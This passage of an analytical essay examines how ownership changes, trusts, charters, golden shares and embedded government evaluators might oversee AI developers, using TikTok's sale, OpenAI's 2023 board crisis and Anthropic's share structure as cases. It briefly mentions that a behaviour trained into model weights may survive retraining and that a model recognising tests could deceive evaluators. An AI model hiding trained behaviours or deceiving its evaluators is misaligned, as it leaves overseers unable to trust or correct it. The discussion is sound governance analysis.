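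The strength of this reply depends on what ByteDance supplies. If it handed over one copy of the algorithm and then withdrew, the remaining danger would be anything already hidden in that copy. If its engineers still provide improvements, each one is another chance to hide something, and Oracle again faces the task that Newman thought impossible. Retraining might not help, because it changes what the algorithm has learned about users' tastes but could leave a hidden function in the surrounding code untouched.

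Other critics doubt that there was ever much danger. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) complains that the concerns "magically melted away" once Trump returned to office and people close to him gained control. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) cites experts who say the earlier restrictions depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the law did make ownership its central test. That was reasonable if the main danger was that Beijing could give ByteDance orders.

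The government's decisions since the sale have also depended on ownership. A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that officials could use the app again, based on a reading of the word "owned" that Techdirt ridicules. Their opinion about ownership is not evidence of how the app's algorithm behaves, but the administration lifted the restrictions in August (Sunil, 2026, *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*).

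### An owner's motive and a system's transparency

The sale changed who can give orders at TikTok's American service and who gains from carrying them out. To take invented numbers, suppose Beijing asks the service to bury certain videos. Managers under ByteDance would obey half the time, and managers under the new owners 5% of the time. Outsiders would notice the manipulation in one case out of ten, whoever was in charge. The chance that Beijing gets its way unnoticed is

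0.5 × 0.9 = 45% under ByteDance

0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% under the new owners

Changing the owner cuts the danger by nine tenths, even though outsiders are no better at detecting manipulation. This is its main attraction when inspection is difficult. But the calculation covers only requests from Beijing. The new owners may have political or commercial reasons to bury videos, and outsiders would still miss nine cases in ten. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argued that the deal had significantly worsened the problems for which TikTok was most criticized.

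Under the 2022 proposal, Oracle would have been an outside contractor reporting to the government. It now owns 15% of the business whose code it helps to review, so it would lose money if it reported a fault serious enough to close the app. Its stake also gives it more reason to protect the service from a former owner.

A new owner of an AI developer would face a harder version of the same problem. The owner could replace the managers immediately, but a harmful behaviour that the previous owner had trained into a model might remain. Engineers can read source code, but model weights contain no readable instructions. The new owner could retrain the model, but would then have to verify that the behaviour was gone.

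TikTok is a poor guide to agreements between equals, because one state imposed the change. The United States could threaten to close its market to a foreign company, and the service it wanted to protect was on its own territory. The United States has no comparable power over an AI laboratory in China that does not need American customers, and China has none over the leading American laboratories. The United States also did not offer China a stake in any American platform or a right to inspect one.

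The sale also had a narrower purpose than an agreement on frontier AI would have. It was meant to protect Americans from a system operating in the United States, and it did not restrict what ByteDance could build elsewhere. ByteDance still owns the original algorithm and can keep developing it in China.

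## Trusts, charters and government shares at AI companies

TikTok's new owners can run it for profit like any other business, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body with a public mission the power to choose most or all of their directors. If such a body could reliably stop a dangerous model, outsiders would have less need to check the models. To do this, the body needs a legal right to intervene and must know when to use it, and its decision has to hold even if staff, investors and customers object.

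### The dismissal that did not hold

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

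The board had the legal right to act as it did. A law firm that reviewed the episode found that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they did so because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about AI safety.

OpenAI's board had an owner's power to exclude Altman from the company's models and offices, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation of the company. If the employees had left, the board would have kept the model weights but lost nearly everyone who knew how to improve them.

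The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The directors explained very little in public during the crisis, so employees and investors had no evidence to judge the decision by. A board is more likely to keep its staff's support if it can show them a failed safety test than if it can only say it has lost confidence in someone.

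The crisis may make boards look weaker than they are, because dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the whole company. Delaying one model for three months would be a much smaller threat, and employees might accept it.

### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all of its directors, under a memorandum with California's attorney general.

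The same memorandum authorizes the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

Many directors sit on both boards. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, who thinks it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a financial interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was heading towards a valuation of $852 billion, which would make the Foundation's stake worth about $220 billion. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have about $22 billion less to spend on charity.

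Two members of the Foundation's board are not directors of the company. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear the directors' discussions but does not share their duty to shareholders.

For an ordinary release, a group of OpenAI staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision, but only if it learns of the problem in time.

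An invented example shows how much the veto depends on information. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model does 10 units of harm, and that halting a safe one costs 1 unit. A committee that knows nothing more compares

release: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

halt: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

It approves every model, so its veto changes nothing. Now give it a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. When the test flags a model, the chance that it is dangerous is

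0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 30%

Releasing the model would cause about 3 units of expected harm and halting it would cause a loss of about 0.7, so the committee halts it. The average loss per model falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. The committee has the same legal powers in both cases but, like Aghion and Tirole's owner, it approves whatever management proposes until it has evidence of its own.

Outsiders have few ways to enforce OpenAI's non-profit mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company, accusing it of betraying that mission, but a federal court dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury trial. Musk said he would appeal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed to act because their job includes supervising charities.

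### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

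| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
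| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and elect their own successors. The trust chooses four of the company's seven directors. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, it could choose one of five, with a plan to raise this to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

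A single vacancy can remove the trust's majority on the board. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. The trust could have filled the seat at any time, but until it did, its directors could not outvote the founders and an investors' representative.

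The voting power of Anthropic's founders will hardly depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The company therefore has about 17 billion shares, and the seven founders together own roughly 10% of them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits but still 50.1% of the general votes.

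Class F disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, Class F votes divide in the same proportions as Class A votes. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would have the most influence after the founders leave. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow down attempts to take over a board.

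### How the trust can be changed

Before the listing, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and the trust had to consent before its special stock could be converted into ordinary shares. But the agreement governing the trust was not public, and loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve it. Anthropic's own 2023 account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes a similar safeguard that lets a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

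Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Some such power is reasonable, since five trustees who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions. But in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board with the support of nearly all his staff, who threatened to resign. At Anthropic, the same alliance could overrule the trust without such a threat.

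Commercial pressure has already changed the structure once. To prepare for the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to approve special voting rights for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The change left the trust's majority of board seats in place, but it weakened outside investors and gave the founders lasting control over the votes the trust does not have.

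Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice is valuable because a transfer may be impossible to reverse. The directors also have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The trustees at that time were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may be good at resisting pressure, but they would need their own technical staff to dispute what Anthropic's researchers told them about a model.

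It is also unclear who would make the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a decision to go to the board.

### Whether weaker profit motives help

Defenders of these structures can point out that a developer's managers make many safety decisions that no outsider sees, such as how long to test a model, whether to repeat an experiment with a worrying result, and how much computing power to give the safety team. Managers have less reason to cut corners if shareholders who want quick returns cannot dismiss them. Like TikTok's change of owner, a trust or charter is meant to work by changing managers' motives.

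A charter can also protect directors who turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken other interests into account.

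But the law permits this more than it requires it. In Delaware, only shareholders, not the people the mission is supposed to protect, can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit. The company also has wide discretion over how to measure whether it is benefiting humanity. Gadinis (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

Nobody knows how either structure would perform if safety became very expensive. Existing listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than the AI companies and sell less dangerous products. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and notes that Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones.

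Companies also take risks for reasons other than profit. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as expecting to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and as unwilling to slow development unless the whole industry does. A founder who had given away all his shares could still release a model too early because he believed a less careful company was about to overtake him. A single company's charter cannot remove that motive, so agreements between companies or governments would still be needed.

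### The government's share in US Steel

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $14.9 billion. US Steel needs the government's consent to do any of the following:

- move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, or change its name
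- reduce the roughly $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised by 2028
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- close plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages

The government can also appoint one independent director. Donald Trump or someone he designates exercises the veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce Departments exercise it afterwards.

The golden share first mattered three months later, in September 2025, when US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the 800 workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the share to block the plan, and the company dropped it.

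Unlike OpenAI's board, the government had its rights in writing, could hardly fail to hear that a steel plant was about to stop work, and was much more powerful than the company. A similar share in an AI developer would work well for decisions that are just as visible, such as selling the company or moving its headquarters abroad. It would work less well against a secret training run or a copy of the weights, because the government would first have to find out about it. Even when a model is released publicly, the government may not know whether it is dangerous. A golden share also covers only the decisions on its list and leaves residual control rights with the owner.

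Ordinary government equity is different because it can bring a claim on profits with very little control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board, and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. If it had owned 10% of Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, its shares would have been worth $150 billion, and halting a model could have cost it billions. Officials responsible for safety would then have been regulating one of the government's own investments.

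Proposals for public stakes in AI developers have mostly been about money. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies governments might consider if AI disrupts the economy. Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal would let governments buy shares alongside everyone else. Neither focuses on giving governments a veto over particular models.

China has gone further in practice. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance now trains some of China's most popular AI models. A director at a subsidiary may not see what its researchers are doing, but the Chinese government has many other ways to get information from a company in Beijing.

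### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to address the lack of information. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft had one Republican supporter in early December and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

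In the compliance condition, evaluators raise p, the chance of detection, while liability raises L. A trust or charter mainly lowers G, what managers gain from an unsafe decision. The two approaches can support each other. In the example of the safety committee, suppose executives who want to release a model pass on only half of the warnings. The committee's average loss per model then rises from about 0.2 to 0.35, halfway to the 0.5 it would lose with no test. Evaluators who see the test results themselves would supply the missing warnings.

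The consultants who considered nuclear inspectors in 1946 worried about recruitment and trade secrets, and both would be problems for AI evaluators too. The AI industry pays researchers far more than the government does, and an evaluator's next employer might want the secrets of the companies they had evaluated. A model that recognises tests could still deceive evaluators. But they could ask why a team had cancelled an experiment, which nobody could learn from a published safety report.

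Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators even without an industry-wide agreement. A company that invites evaluators can presumably also ask them to leave, so a law would protect their access better than a voluntary promise.

### The view from a rival capital

These arrangements would do little to help a Chinese official find out whether an American developer was keeping to a limit on training. The Foundation, the trust and the proposed evaluators all operate under American law, and none has a duty to report to Beijing. One of Anthropic's trustees runs a national security think tank in Washington, and another belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on security. Their experience may reassure Americans but would give the official another reason for doubt.

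The structures also offer little protection if the American government wants a model built. A trust can choose directors who refuse, but Congress can change the law under which they hold office. Anthropic has fought the Trump administration in court this year, which shows that a developer can resist its own government, but a foreign rival could not rely on the developer winning.

American officials would have the same difficulty with Chinese arrangements. The Chinese state got a board seat at the ByteDance subsidiary through its 1% stake, and American politicians cited that stake as a reason to distrust TikTok.
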